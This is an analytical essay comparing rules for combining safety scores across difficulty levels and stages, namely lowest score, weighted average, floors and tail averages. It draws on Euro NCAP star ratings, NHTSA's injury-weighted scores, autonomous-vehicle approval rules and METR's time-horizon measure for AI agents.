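IEC 61508 and the ICAO scale support taking the lowest score across things other than difficulty levels. A self-driving car's parts, such as its sensors, prediction software and brakes, must all work in the same situation, so engineers have good reason to cap a claim about the whole car by its weakest part. That doesn't mean the car's results in easy, medium and hard conditions should be combined the same way. NTNU defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its functions satisfactorily "under all the stated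 conditions", and the failure probability that determines the safety integrity level is an average over the time between tests.

### Improvements that the rule ignores

The main objection to the lowest-score rule is that it ignores everything outside the worst level. Suppose A's maker eliminates every failure at the easy and medium levels. A's failures fall from 28 to 10 per 10,000 situations, but its lowest score stays at 90%. If A's score at the easy level instead drops from 99.9% to 90%, its easy failures rise from 9 to 900, and its lowest score is still 90%. A maker judged only on the lowest score has no reason to spend money preventing that decline.

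The rule can also favour a system that does more harm overall. It ranks B above A, although B causes more failures and injuries in the usual mix. The problem is clearer with a third invented system, C, which handles 97.1% of situations at every level.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Hard | 90.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Lowest score | 90.0% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
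| Failures per 10,000 situations | 28 | 57 | 290 |

Ranked by lowest score, C is the best of the three, a tenth of a point ahead of B, but it fails about five times as often as B and ten times as often as A. C has fewer failures than B only if hard situations outnumber easy ones by at least 24 to one, even with no medium situations. To prefer C, an authority would therefore have to believe that nearly all situations are hard.

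### Why a certificate is not a ranking

Defenders of the rule answer that a certifying authority decides, for each system separately, whether the public can rely on it in the approved conditions, rather than choosing the best system. With a floor of 90% at every level, A, B and C would all pass without being ranked, and buyers and operators could then choose the one that does the least harm. On this view, the table of A, B and C is an objection only to ranking systems by their lowest score, which nobody should do.

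The reply is right about systems that pass, but a certificate still ranks them above systems that fail. With a floor of 95%, the authority approves B and C and refuses A, the system with the fewest failures. If operators then run B instead of A, the refusal causes more failures. If they leave the job to human drivers instead, the effect on failures depends on how those drivers compare with A.

A refusal need not be permanent. A's maker can improve A's performance on the hard level and apply again, or it can apply for a narrower operational design domain, an option that a ranking does not offer. If that domain could leave out the whole hard level, A's lowest score would rise to 99%, and A would pass the 95% floor with no change to its software. But the maker cannot leave out the whole level, because even the narrowest domain includes close cut-ins.

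A 95% floor for every difficulty level allows the same 5% failure rate in gentle traffic as in an emergency. C passes it easily, despite failing in nearly 3% of the simplest situations. ICAO expects more in routine conditions than in unexpected ones. Under that approach, C would fail if the floor for easy situations were, say, 99%. A could pass with a lower floor at the hard level, if the authority judged a failure rate of one in ten tolerable there.

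Requiring a minimum score at every difficulty level doesn't limit total harm as tightly as an authority might want, because a system can score just above each minimum. IEC 61508 deals with the same weakness by requiring both a cap set by the weakest part and a target for the whole function. Liu and colleagues likewise combine a pass-all test of driving skills with an estimate of the overall crash rate. Used this way, the lowest score can rule a system out but isn't enough to approve it.

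The reply doesn't help with ratings, because ratings are meant to let buyers compare products. Euro NCAP sets a car's stars by the lowest of its scores, so the objection that this ignores improvements in the other scores applies in full.

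## How Euro NCAP's car ratings use the lowest score

Since 2009, Euro NCAP has given each car it tests a single overall rating of up to five stars. It replaced the scoring rules at the start of 2026, and Euro NCAP (2025) calls this the largest revision since the overall rating began. The stars follow a lowest-score rule, but Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average of the same scores for a different purpose. Readers can therefore compare the two rules on the same car, using Euro NCAP's own weights.

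### Four stages and the worst score

Euro NCAP scores a car out of 100 in each of four stages, from ordinary driving to the aftermath of a crash. Safe Driving covers equipment for ordinary driving, such as seat-belt reminders, speed assistance and systems that check whether the driver is paying attention. Crash Avoidance covers emergency braking and lane keeping. Crash Protection covers crash tests and impacts on pedestrians and cyclists. Post-Crash Safety covers features that help rescuers, such as automatic emergency calls.

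Within a stage, Euro NCAP adds up the points from its tests, so a strong result in one test can make up for a weak one in another. Across stages, it applies what it calls the "worst score principle". To earn a given number of stars, a car must reach the threshold for that number in all four stages.

| Stars | Full threshold, every stage | Safe Driving, 2026 | Safe Driving, 2027 | Crash Avoidance, 2026 |
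|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The lower thresholds in the last three columns give carmakers time to adapt. Crash Avoidance moves to the full thresholds in 2027 and Safe Driving in 2028.

Until then, a car's lowest score does not always decide its stars. Suppose a car tested in 2026 scores 62 for Safe Driving, 75 for Crash Avoidance, 85 for Crash Protection and 79 for Post-Crash Safety. Its Safe Driving score is high enough for five stars, but its Post-Crash Safety score is not, so the car gets four.

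Euro NCAP also limits the rating of a car that badly fails to protect one part of the body. Testers grade each body region of a crash-test dummy by colour, and a red region scores no points. A car with a red region gets at most four stars, even if every stage score is above 80. Without this cap, adding up the points within Crash Protection could hide a serious weakness. For instance, the rear-impact tests carry only 5 of the stage's 100 points, so a car that did nothing to protect the driver's neck in them could still score more than 95. The cap applies to physical tests but not to computer simulations.

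### Borrowing up to five points

The 2026 rules let a car that misses a stage's threshold borrow up to five points from a neighbouring stage that has points to spare. This applies only to the first three stages, which are, in order, Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance and Crash Protection.

Under the full thresholds, a car scoring 77 in Safe Driving, 88 in Crash Avoidance, 84 in Crash Protection and 85 in the fourth stage would get four stars based on its lowest score. But Crash Avoidance is eight points above the five-star threshold, and three of those points can be moved to Safe Driving, so the car gets five stars. If the scores were 77, 80, 92 and 85, the car would stay at four stars. Crash Protection would be twelve points above the threshold, but its points can't be moved to Safe Driving because the two stages aren't adjacent.

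Euro NCAP says it created the rule mainly to improve the "mathematical stability" of the rating. If a maker designs a car to score 80 for Safe Driving and testers measure 79, the car would lose a star under a strict lowest-score rule. Euro NCAP's rule lets it keep the star if it has a spare point in the next stage.

The rule still leaves a sharp threshold, which moves from 80 to 75 for a car with five points to spare in Crash Avoidance. A maker who counts on the loan and designs for 75 is as exposed to a poor test result as before. The rule protects cars whose makers aimed for the old threshold and just missed.

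Euro NCAP's second reason is that technology in neighbouring stages can address similar crashes. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, who helped to develop the new tests, likewise write in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that good performance in one stage can compensate for a shortfall in a neighbouring one.

The stages partly back one another up, which is a reason to doubt that the weakest stage should decide the rating at all. If the car brakes in time, nobody needs the airbag, and if the airbag works well, fewer people need the ambulance. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 give extra credit where one part can stand in for another, whereas Euro NCAP allows five points. But the backup is far from complete. Emergency braking does little for a driver whose car is hit from the side at a junction, who depends on Crash Protection alone.

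### One point, one star

The next table applies the full thresholds to two invented cars, P and Q. The weighted average uses Euro NCAP's weights of 20% for Safe Driving, 20% for Crash Avoidance, 50% for Crash Protection and 10% for Post-Crash Safety.

| Car | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash | Weighted average | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 92 | 90 | 69 | 89.3 | 3 |
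| P with one more point | 95 | 92 | 90 | 70 | 89.4 | 4 |
| Q | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 5 |

P gets three stars because its Post-Crash Safety score of 69 is below the four-star threshold of 70. Points from other stages can't make up the shortfall, because the compensation rule doesn't cover Post-Crash Safety. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so even 69.9 would leave P with three stars. One more point in Post-Crash Safety would give P a fourth star, while raising its weighted average by a tenth of a point.

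Euro NCAP says the weights reflect the relative importance of the four stages, but it uses the weighted average only to rank cars for its annual Best in Class awards. P gets three stars and Q gets five, although P's weighted average is well above Q's. A buyer who looks only at the stars would have no reason to suspect that Q is worse in three of the four stages, including the one with half the weight.

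The lowest-score rule is easier to defend as an incentive, because it gives makers a reason to improve areas they have neglected. Post-Crash Safety includes 5 points for supplying an emergency response guide and 35 for rescue sheets, the documents that show rescue crews how a car is built. P's maker could probably gain its missing point there for much less than it would cost to redesign the body. Under the weighted average, the same work would add almost nothing to the score, so a maker might never do it.

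But a car gains a star only when its scores reach the next threshold. Once P has 70 points for Post-Crash Safety, the next nine points earn no star. Raising Crash Protection from 90 to 100 earns none either, although Euro NCAP's weights make that worth fifty times as much as P's extra point. Q's maker has no reason to improve the car unless it hopes for a Best in Class award, which most cars will not win.

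The steps between star ratings matter because carmakers care about stars. Claims Journal (2025) reports that carmakers in the United States covet five-star ratings, which many buyers consider. *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that fewer than 30% of the 1979 models it tested would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash, compared with 98% of 2007 models. Ratings were one cause of the improvement, but American law also made front airbags compulsory in those years. With nearly every car in the top two bands, buyers could learn little from the stars about the differences between cars. NHTSA then reset its bands, much as Euro NCAP is now raising its thresholds.

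### The Assisted Driving grade

Euro NCAP publishes a separate grade for systems that steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while the driver supervises. These systems are not autonomous, because the driver remains responsible throughout, but the grade is a good test case for combining rules because Euro NCAP takes the lower of two scores and then adds a third.

Each of the three scores is out of 100. Vehicle Assistance measures how well the system controls speed and steering. Driver Engagement measures how well it keeps the driver involved, and includes whether the maker describes it honestly. Safety Backup measures what happens in an emergency, for example when a sensor fails or the driver passes out. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) calls the first step the balance principle:

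Total = the smaller of Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement + Safety Backup

A total of 160 or more earns Very Good, 140 Good, 120 Moderate and 100 Entry. Euro NCAP used the same bands in its *Assisted Driving Highway Assist Systems Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), which applied to the first ten cars it graded. One of them was Tesla's Model 3 with Autopilot. *World's first Assisted Driving Grading unveiled*, by Thatcham Research, the British organisation that ran the programme with Euro NCAP, lists the Model 3's scores as 91 for Vehicle Assistance, 36 for Driver Engagement and 95 for Safety Backup. Its scores for Vehicle Assistance and Safety Backup were the highest of the ten cars, and its score for Driver Engagement was the lowest.

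The table shows the result the car would have received under different rules for combining those scores, and where it would have ranked if the same rule had applied to all ten cars.

| Rule | Model 3's result | Grade | Place among ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the first two scores, plus Safety Backup (Euro NCAP's rule) | 131 | Moderate | 6th |
| Average of the first two scores, plus Safety Backup | 158.5 | Good | 4th |
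| Vehicle Assistance plus Safety Backup, with no cap | 186 | Very Good | 1st |
| Lowest of all three scores | 36 | none | 10th |

Euro NCAP's datasheet gives the Vehicle Assistance score as 91.7, but The Truth About Cars' *Euro NCAP Develops Assisted Driving Assessment, Bashes Autopilot* gives it as 87. Using 87 would make the second and third totals 156.5 and 182, but the grades and places would be the same.

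The same car could therefore have come first or last, depending on the rule. Euro NCAP's rule falls in between because it takes the lower of only two of the scores. The Model 3's 95 for Safety Backup makes up for much of its 36, and without the 95 it would not have earned a grade.

Euro NCAP takes the lower of those two scores because both apply to the same driver at the same moment. According to its *2020 Assisted Driving Tests* (2020), good performance in one is not helpful without good performance in the other. A driver who finds the car very capable may stop watching the road.

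If that is right, the rule may be too lenient. With Driver Engagement at 36, the total is the same whether Vehicle Assistance is 36 or 91. But drivers are more tempted to look away when the system is more capable, so a car that scores 91 for assistance and 36 for engagement could be more dangerous than one that scores 36 for both. Subtracting points for the gap between the two scores would account for this.

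Taking the lower score also changes what a maker gains from each improvement. An extra point for Driver Engagement would have raised the Model 3's total by a full point, compared with half a point under an average, while an extra point for Vehicle Assistance would have added nothing. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3 Autopilot* (2020), the car's datasheet, lists 36.5 points for Driver Engagement, including 10 of the 25 available for consumer information. Under the 2020 rules, a system earned 10 points if its name contained a word such as "assist", and none if it contained "auto" or "pilot". If Tesla had changed only Autopilot's name, to one that earned those 10 points, the total would have risen to 141.5 and the grade from Moderate to Good.

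The name does affect safety if it leads drivers to expect too much. But it is odd that a new name could have raised the grade without any fix to the steering assistance, which switched off whenever the driver steered around an obstacle. The car lost all 25 points for driving collaboration because of that fault.

Tesla did not take the easy points, and its Model S was graded Moderate again. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reports that the car, whose system was still called Autopilot, scored 30% on the lower-of-two measure and 94% on Safety Backup, for a total of 124. An incentive works only if the maker wants the grade, and this grade is not part of the star rating.

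Since 2026, Euro NCAP has deducted at least 25 of the 100 Safe Driving points from any car with an assisted-driving system that earns less than half the points for driver monitoring or less than half the points for driving collaboration. The 2020 Model 3 scored 10 out of 25 for monitoring and would have fallen short on both.

### The American alternative: weighting by injuries

NHTSA's overall rating is an average. For each kind of crash, the agency estimates a car's risk of injury and divides it by a baseline of 15%, roughly the average for cars when it set the scale. A relative risk of 0.5 means half the baseline risk. It then combines three of these figures:

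Overall score = 5/12 × frontal + 4/12 × side + 3/12 × rollover

NHTSA says it weights each kind of crash by its share of injuries to belted occupants. Its ratings page still describes the calculation this way, although it does not give the fractions. Lower scores are better, and a score below 0.67 earns five stars.

Suppose a car has relative risks of 0.4 in frontal crashes, 0.3 in side crashes and 1.4 in rollovers, and that people in average cars suffer 1,200 injuries: 500 in frontal crashes, 400 in side crashes and 300 in rollovers. If people had been in this car instead, there would have been 200, 120 and 420 injuries, or 740 in all. That is 62% of the average, so the car gets five stars. It would get three for rollover alone, so a lowest-score rule would give it three overall.

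The American score is thus an estimate of expected harm, which is the kind of score supporters of averaging want. Its accuracy depends on the assumptions that each test represents all crashes of its type and that the car crashes as often as other cars do. Buyers can compare overall scores only between cars of similar weight, because the frontal test simulates a collision with a car of the same weight.

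When NHTSA proposed a combined rating, some commenters warned that it could mislead buyers by hiding poor results. The agency went ahead but agreed to keep publishing the separate scores, so a buyer worried about rollovers can still find the three-star score.

NHTSA also declined to weight everything by exposure. General Motors had proposed counting the driver's risk more heavily than the passengers' because most cars carry only a driver. NHTSA chose a plain average of the seats in each crash test because it thought makers would otherwise have little reason to fit advanced safety systems for passengers. This matters most in the side-impact test, where the rear-seat dummy generally faces a higher risk than the driver. The agency gave up some accuracy in measuring total harm to avoid leaving passengers badly protected.

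For a single person in a single crash, NHTSA uses different arithmetic. If a dummy has a 5% risk of a head injury and an 8% risk of a chest injury, the agency treats the two as independent and calculates the chance of at least one:

0.05 + 0.08 − (0.05 × 0.08) = 0.126

Using the lowest score fits here because the same crash threatens both the head and the chest, and poor protection of either can leave the occupant seriously injured. The agency averages the scores for frontal crashes and rollovers, which are normally separate events.

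The scheme is likely to stay as it is for a while. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) summarises an August 2026 proposal to delay an updated overall rating by two years.

### Do the stars predict injuries?

The best-known evidence comes from Sweden. In 2010 Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall published a comparison of Euro NCAP results with injuries in real crashes. They used police records of collisions between two cars, because both cars are then in the same crash and differences in injury say something about the cars. The method counts the crashes in which both drivers were hurt (x₁), only the driver of the car under study (x₂), or only the other driver (x₃). The relative risk is

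R = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃)

If both drivers were hurt in 40 crashes, only the studied car's driver in 20, and only the other driver in 40, then R is 60/80, or 0.75.

Five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than two-star cars, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, and a 68% lower risk of fatal injury. The fatal-injury estimate has a margin of about 32 percentage points either way because there were few deaths. The results are still encouraging because the benefit was largest for the worst injuries, which crash tests are mainly meant to prevent.

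None of this is evidence for or against the lowest-score rule, because the study covered cars rated before the overall rating existed. Their stars for adult occupants came almost entirely from crash tests, with a few points for seat-belt reminders. The 2026 scheme is too new to have a crash record. Even a strong link between today's stars and injuries wouldn't show whether the lowest score works better than the weighted average, because cars that do well in one stage often do well in the others, so the two measures would usually be high or low together. A proper test would compare models like P and Q, which the two measures rank in opposite orders, and see which ones injure fewer people. Such pairs may be rare, and a model sold in modest numbers may have too few serious crashes for a reliable comparison.

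### Crash severity is inside a stage

Euro NCAP uses the lowest score across kinds of protection, but it adds up points across difficulty levels. Its frontal crash tests have three severities, at 35, 50 and 56 km/h, all within Crash Protection. The 50 km/h crash test is worth 20 points and the 35 km/h test 10. The 56 km/h crash is one of several cases that share another 10 points for sled tests and simulations. A car that got none of those 10 points and full marks elsewhere in Crash Protection would score 90 for that stage, well above the five-star threshold.

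The scheme is therefore a poor precedent for applying a lowest-score rule to difficulty levels. Euro NCAP has been moving towards milder crash tests. The 35 km/h test replaced one at 50 km/h in 2026, and Ellway and colleagues explain that a large share of injured occupants, especially older people, are hurt in frequent, low-severity crashes. This argument is based on exposure, or how often such crashes happen. A scheme that judged cars only by the hardest crash would give carmakers no reason to fit restraints that adapt to milder ones.

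Euro NCAP also loosens its pass standard in the most severe crashes. For the dummy that represents a small woman, the chest may compress by up to 34 mm in the 35 and 50 km/h crashes and up to 42 mm at 56 km/h. The stricter limit is based on the risk to a 65-year-old and the looser one on the risk to a 45-year-old. Aviation language examiners similarly forgive more mistakes when something unexpected happens.

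Euro NCAP has also dropped a lowest-score rule within Crash Protection. Under the old scheme, the score for adult occupants depended on whichever body region did worst between the driver and the front passenger. Since 2026, testers have scored each seat separately. Ellway and colleagues say this was necessary because dummies of different sizes now sit in the same seat in different tests, and that it gives a more accurate picture of the car. The only part of the old rule that remains is the cap for a red body region, which can lower a car's rating from five stars to four but no further.

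## Rules between the two, and the case for reporting every level

Euro NCAP softens its lowest-score rule slightly by letting a car use up to five points from a neighbouring stage. Other formulas let a designer choose any point from the lowest score to the average.

### A floor, then an average

An authority can apply the two rules one after the other. It first rejects every system that scores below a floor at any difficulty level, then ranks the rest by exposure-weighted average. With a floor of 95%, it rejects A, which scores 90% at the hard level. B then ranks ahead of C, with 57 failures per 10,000 situations against C's 290. Ranking by the lowest score alone mistakenly put C first.

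The winner depends heavily on where the floor is set. At 90%, all three systems pass and A comes first with 28 failures. At 91%, A fails and B comes first with twice as many failures. The authority needs a reason from outside the formula for preferring 91% to 90%.

### Power means

A power mean has no cut-off. The designer picks an exponent p and calculates

Power mean = (e₁s₁ᵖ + e₂s₂ᵖ + … + eₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p)

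With p = 1, this is the exposure-weighted average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because 1/p has no value, but as p approaches 0 from either side, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its exposure.

A designer who uses the geometric mean to catch weak levels will catch little short of total failure. The geometric mean looks attractive because a zero at any level makes the whole result zero. A system that always fails at the hard level and never fails elsewhere has an exposure-weighted average of 99% and a geometric mean of zero. But if it handles one hard situation in a hundred, its geometric mean rises to 95.5%.

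The geometric means for A and B are 99.71% and 99.43%, almost the same as their averages of 99.72% and 99.43%. All the scores are so close to 100% that p has to fall to about −22 before B overtakes A.

A designer could instead apply the same formula to failure rates, with exponents above 1 so that high failure rates count for more. B then overtakes A at an exponent of about 1.5. Both versions use the same test data, and nobody has an independent reason to choose −22 or 1.5, so an authority would struggle to defend either exponent in public.

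### The tail average

The tail average is the failure rate over a chosen share of situations, such as the worst 10%. Financial analysts use it to measure heavy losses and call it conditional value at risk. For A, the worst 10% consists of the hard level, where A fails most often and which makes up 1% of use, and the medium level, which is the next worst and makes up the other 9%. Out of 10,000 situations, 1,000 are at these two levels. A fails in 10 + 9 = 19 of them, or 1.9%, and B fails in 3 + 9 = 12, or 1.2%.

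| Worst share of situations | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 3.0% | B |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.2% | B |
| 27.5% | 0.75% | 0.75% | level |
| 50% | 0.46% | 0.64% | A |
| 100% | 0.28% | 0.57% | A |

The 1% tail contains only hard situations, so it gives the same ranking as the lowest score. The 100% tail contains every situation, so it gives the same ranking as the exposure-weighted average. The ranking flips at 27.5%. At 10%, B has 7 fewer failures than A. Beyond that, each extra 1,000 easy situations adds one failure for A and five for B, so A catches up after 1,750 extra situations.

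Unlike the exponent of a power mean, the width of the tail has a practical meaning. The 10% tail average is the failure rate under the least favourable mix in which no level is more than ten times as common as the authority estimated. For A, that mix is 10% hard situations, 90% medium and none easy. An authority that trusts its estimates to within a factor of three should use a tail of one third, which favours A. If its estimates could be off by a factor of ten, it should use the 10% tail, which favours B. The tail average is therefore the easiest of these formulas to justify, provided the authority can say how wrong its exposure estimates might be.

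It also puts C last for any tail wider than about 5%. But a narrow tail still leaves out most of the easy level. If A's easy score fell from 99.9% to 99%, its easy failures would rise from 9 to 90 per 10,000 situations, but its 10% tail average would stay at 1.9%.

### Floors that follow from exposure

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) offers a way to choose floors. Myers and Saigol worked at the Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre, on a database of simulated driving scenarios for government approval tests. There were so many tests to mark that a computer had to decide which systems passed.

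They separated rules that a car must always follow from harms that must not happen too often. If all other road users behave reasonably, the car must never collide with anyone, and one collision in any test fails the whole system. If another driver does something unreasonable, even a good system might crash, so the regulator limits how often such crashes may happen. It also limits how often the car may cut safety margins or confuse other drivers. The car must obey traffic rules when others behave reasonably, but it may occasionally break one to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing.

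For the harms that may sometimes happen, the regulator sets a tolerable rate λ for each degree of severity. In a scenario with exposure e, the share of tests that may end in that harm is

Allowed share = λ / e

The same calculation works for difficulty levels. Suppose the regulator tolerates 10 failures per 10,000 situations from each level.

| Level | Situations | Allowed failures | Floor | A | B |
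|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 10 | 99.89% | 99.9%, pass | 99.5%, fail |
| Medium | 900 | 10 | 98.89% | 99.0%, pass | 99.0%, pass |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 90.00% | 90.0%, pass | 97.0%, pass |

A passes and B fails, which reverses the result under an equal floor of 95%. The floors are highest where the system spends most of its time, because a small failure rate does the most damage there.

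The method allows a system to fail every time in any scenario that makes up fewer than 10 in 10,000 situations, because the allowed share of failures is then above 100%. The ban on collisions with people who behave reasonably closes much of this gap, but a child who runs into the road would presumably count as behaving unreasonably. The regulator would also need to limit total failures, because the allowances add up to at most 30 per 10,000 with three levels but could reach 500 with fifty scenarios.

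Myers and Saigol set limits on harm of a given severity "or worse". Without those words, a car about to exceed its limit for unsafe gaps could pass by crashing instead. They also showed that strict limits are hard to check. If the limit is one fatal outcome in 10 million runs, a car that only just exceeds it would still have a 37% chance of no fatal outcomes in 10 million simulated runs.

They considered and rejected a stricter design, in which the car must do at least as well as a model driver in every scenario. A regulator would first have to build and verify that model driver, and makers might then have to copy its decisions.

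### Safety gates inside an average

Researchers who compare driving software often build the floor into the score itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, present 20,000 recorded driving clips of unusual or difficult scenes, each 20 seconds long. The software plans the next five seconds of driving from the key moment of a clip, and the plan gets this score:

Clip score = no collision × on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × human-likeness)

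Human-likeness measures how closely the plan matches what the recorded vehicle did. If either of the two terms outside the bracket is zero, the clip scores zero, so a plan can't make up for a collision with comfort or progress.

The gates apply only within a clip, though. Huang and colleagues then average the clip scores, so good clips make up for bad ones. The best version of their model, nuVLA, scored 73.1 overall and 96.25 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Another version scored 96.84 on collisions but only 71.6 overall, because it left the road more often and drove less like the recordings. For the best version, one more collision in every 100 clips would lower the overall score by about three quarters of a point, and an improvement of less than two points in human-likeness would offset that. If the gates had applied to the whole test, so that one collision meant a score of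 zero, every model would have scored zero.

The weights inside the bracket are a matter of judgement, but the researchers tried five sets and the same version of nuVLA came first each time. A bigger limitation is that almost all the clips show difficult driving. An AI model rated candidate clips for difficulty from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept those rated 5 or higher that human experts then confirmed. The result is therefore closer to a score for the hard level than to a summary of all levels. Another limitation is that the other cars replay their recorded movements and don't react to the plan.

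### Publishing the whole profile

All these formulas reduce the performance profile to one figure, and readers cannot recover the profile from it. For example, B's exposure-weighted average is 99.43%, the same as that of a system that never fails in easy or medium situations and fails in 57% of hard ones.

Someone who has the profile can calculate any of the summaries and apply their own exposures. Suppose a taxi firm expects the usual mix of 90% easy, 9% medium and 1% hard situations, and a school shuttle operator expects 70%, 20% and 10%. The taxi firm would calculate 28 failures per 10,000 situations for A and 57 for B, and choose A. The shuttle operator would calculate 127 and 85, and choose B. Each choice would be right for that operator's mix, so no single published ranking could serve both.

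Robotaxi figures already come partly broken down. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo's claims that its vehicles have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Separate figures show whether safety improves for one group while worsening for another, which a total can't show. But these figures are broken down by who was injured, not by how hard the situation was, so a reader can't tell whether the advantage holds in the hardest conditions.

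Even when every level is reported, an authority must still say yes or no, and most buyers won't study a table. NHTSA addressed this problem in its car ratings by publishing a combined score along with the separate ones. An authority issuing a certificate can instead approve the system only in the conditions where its scores are good enough. It still has to choose a minimum score for each condition, but a system that falls below one loses approval only for that condition.

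The *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) from HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle engineering company, describes one form such an approval could take. The maker lists in a matrix which combinations of operating conditions, driving abilities and working equipment are allowed. If a sensor fails or the weather turns bad, the vehicle may have to slow down, give up certain manoeuvres or avoid parts of its route. For A, that could mean full speed in good conditions and a lower limit where close cut-ins are common.

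### The UN rules and the safety case

The United Nations rules of 2026 leave more of this to the maker. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and they come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says these countries are expected to start adopting all or part of it in their national rules, or to explain in writing why they can't. UN Regulation No. 185, which is still a draft and open to objections, is for the parties to a 1958 agreement, who recognise one another's approvals.

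Both versions rely on a safety case, in which the maker sets out claims about the system's safety, the evidence for them and an argument connecting the evidence to the claims. The maker must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, and report on how the vehicles perform after launch. Assessors review this material and can run their own tests to confirm it.

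Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules have no "single, bright-line performance metric" that every system must reach. One of the drafting group's chairs told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

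Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the comparison with a competent human driver as a general concept. It would have makers explain how they apply it, let them use more than one approach, and presume no approach better than another. On that reading, the maker chooses between an average and a floor. A's maker could argue that its system fails less often overall than a careful driver, and B's maker could argue that its system performs as well as a careful driver even in hard situations. Each could win approval by using the rule that suits its own system.

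GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists another proposal for the guidance, from the engineering body SAE, under which a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. This is close to the expected-harm approach. The European Commission suggested a footnote stating that no single item, such as the type of scenario or the operating environment, can show on its own that a maker has tested enough. That favours something like a profile.

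Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, told NHTSA that comparing a system with an imaginary human driver is insufficient without objective ways to measure the comparison. It also warned that, without independent review, the maker alone would decide whether its system is safe enough. A British paper from September, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in the adopted Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

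A safety case has an advantage over a formula because an assessor can ask about a weak level and reject a poor answer. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommended safety cases partly because they allow different ways of showing that a vehicle is safe. The quality of the verdict depends on the assessor, who needs the score at every level to know which questions to ask.

### Leaving out the hard conditions

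Approving only the conditions that a profile supports makes it easy for makers to raise their lowest score by excluding difficult conditions. Suppose 40 of the 100 hard situations A meets are at night in heavy rain, and 8 of its 10 failures happen there. If the maker excludes heavy rain at night, A fails 2 of the remaining 60 and scores 96.7%, which is enough to pass a 95% floor.

Supporters of narrow approvals reply that this result is honest, because the new certificate covers fewer conditions and A meets the standard in those. Passengers and pedestrians no longer encounter A in the conditions where it failed most. A maker who wants approval for rain again has to improve the system first, which is the incentive the authority wanted.

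The reply holds only if the car can recognise the excluded conditions and handle them when they occur. Rain can start in the middle of a trip, so the car needs a safe way to stop or hand over control. The UN rules cover how a system behaves at the edge of its operational design domain, and one of the guidance proposals would let assessors test inside that domain, at its boundary or outside it. Britain's draft safety principles include staying within the limits of the authorisation.

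HORIBA MIRA would require the approved domain to include every foreseeable situation that the system has to detect and react to immediately. A maker could then exclude mountain roads or snowstorms, but not close cut-ins, where another driver swerves in front of the car on an approved road.

If A is not approved for rainy nights, the effect on total harm depends on what replaces it then, as it does after any refusal. The authority should also publish how much of the intended use the approval covers. Otherwise, a car that scores 97% but is approved only for fine weather would look better than one that scores 95% and is approved all year round.

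### The hardest level that a system can handle

A tester can fix the success rate and report the hardest conditions in which the system reaches it, instead of fixing the conditions and reporting a success rate. The results for the three invented systems depend on the target success rate.

| Target success rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | medium | hard | hard |
| 99% | medium | medium | none |
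| 99.9% | easy | none | none |

This summary can be calculated without exposures, and an authority can base an approval directly on it. An authority that requires 99% could approve A and B for easy and medium conditions. But the ranking depends on the target, just as it depends on the height of a floor. B and C look best at 95%, while A looks best at 99.9%.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a summary of this kind for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, run an agent on many tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half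 the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

In METR's estimates from late 2025, the order of two models depends on the target success rate. At 50%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80%, Opus 4.5 was behind, with 27 minutes against 32. Its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so it did better on long tasks and slightly worse on short ones. If both models' success curves have the shape that METR assumes, they cross at tasks of about 45 minutes. Models released in 2026 can complete much longer tasks than either.

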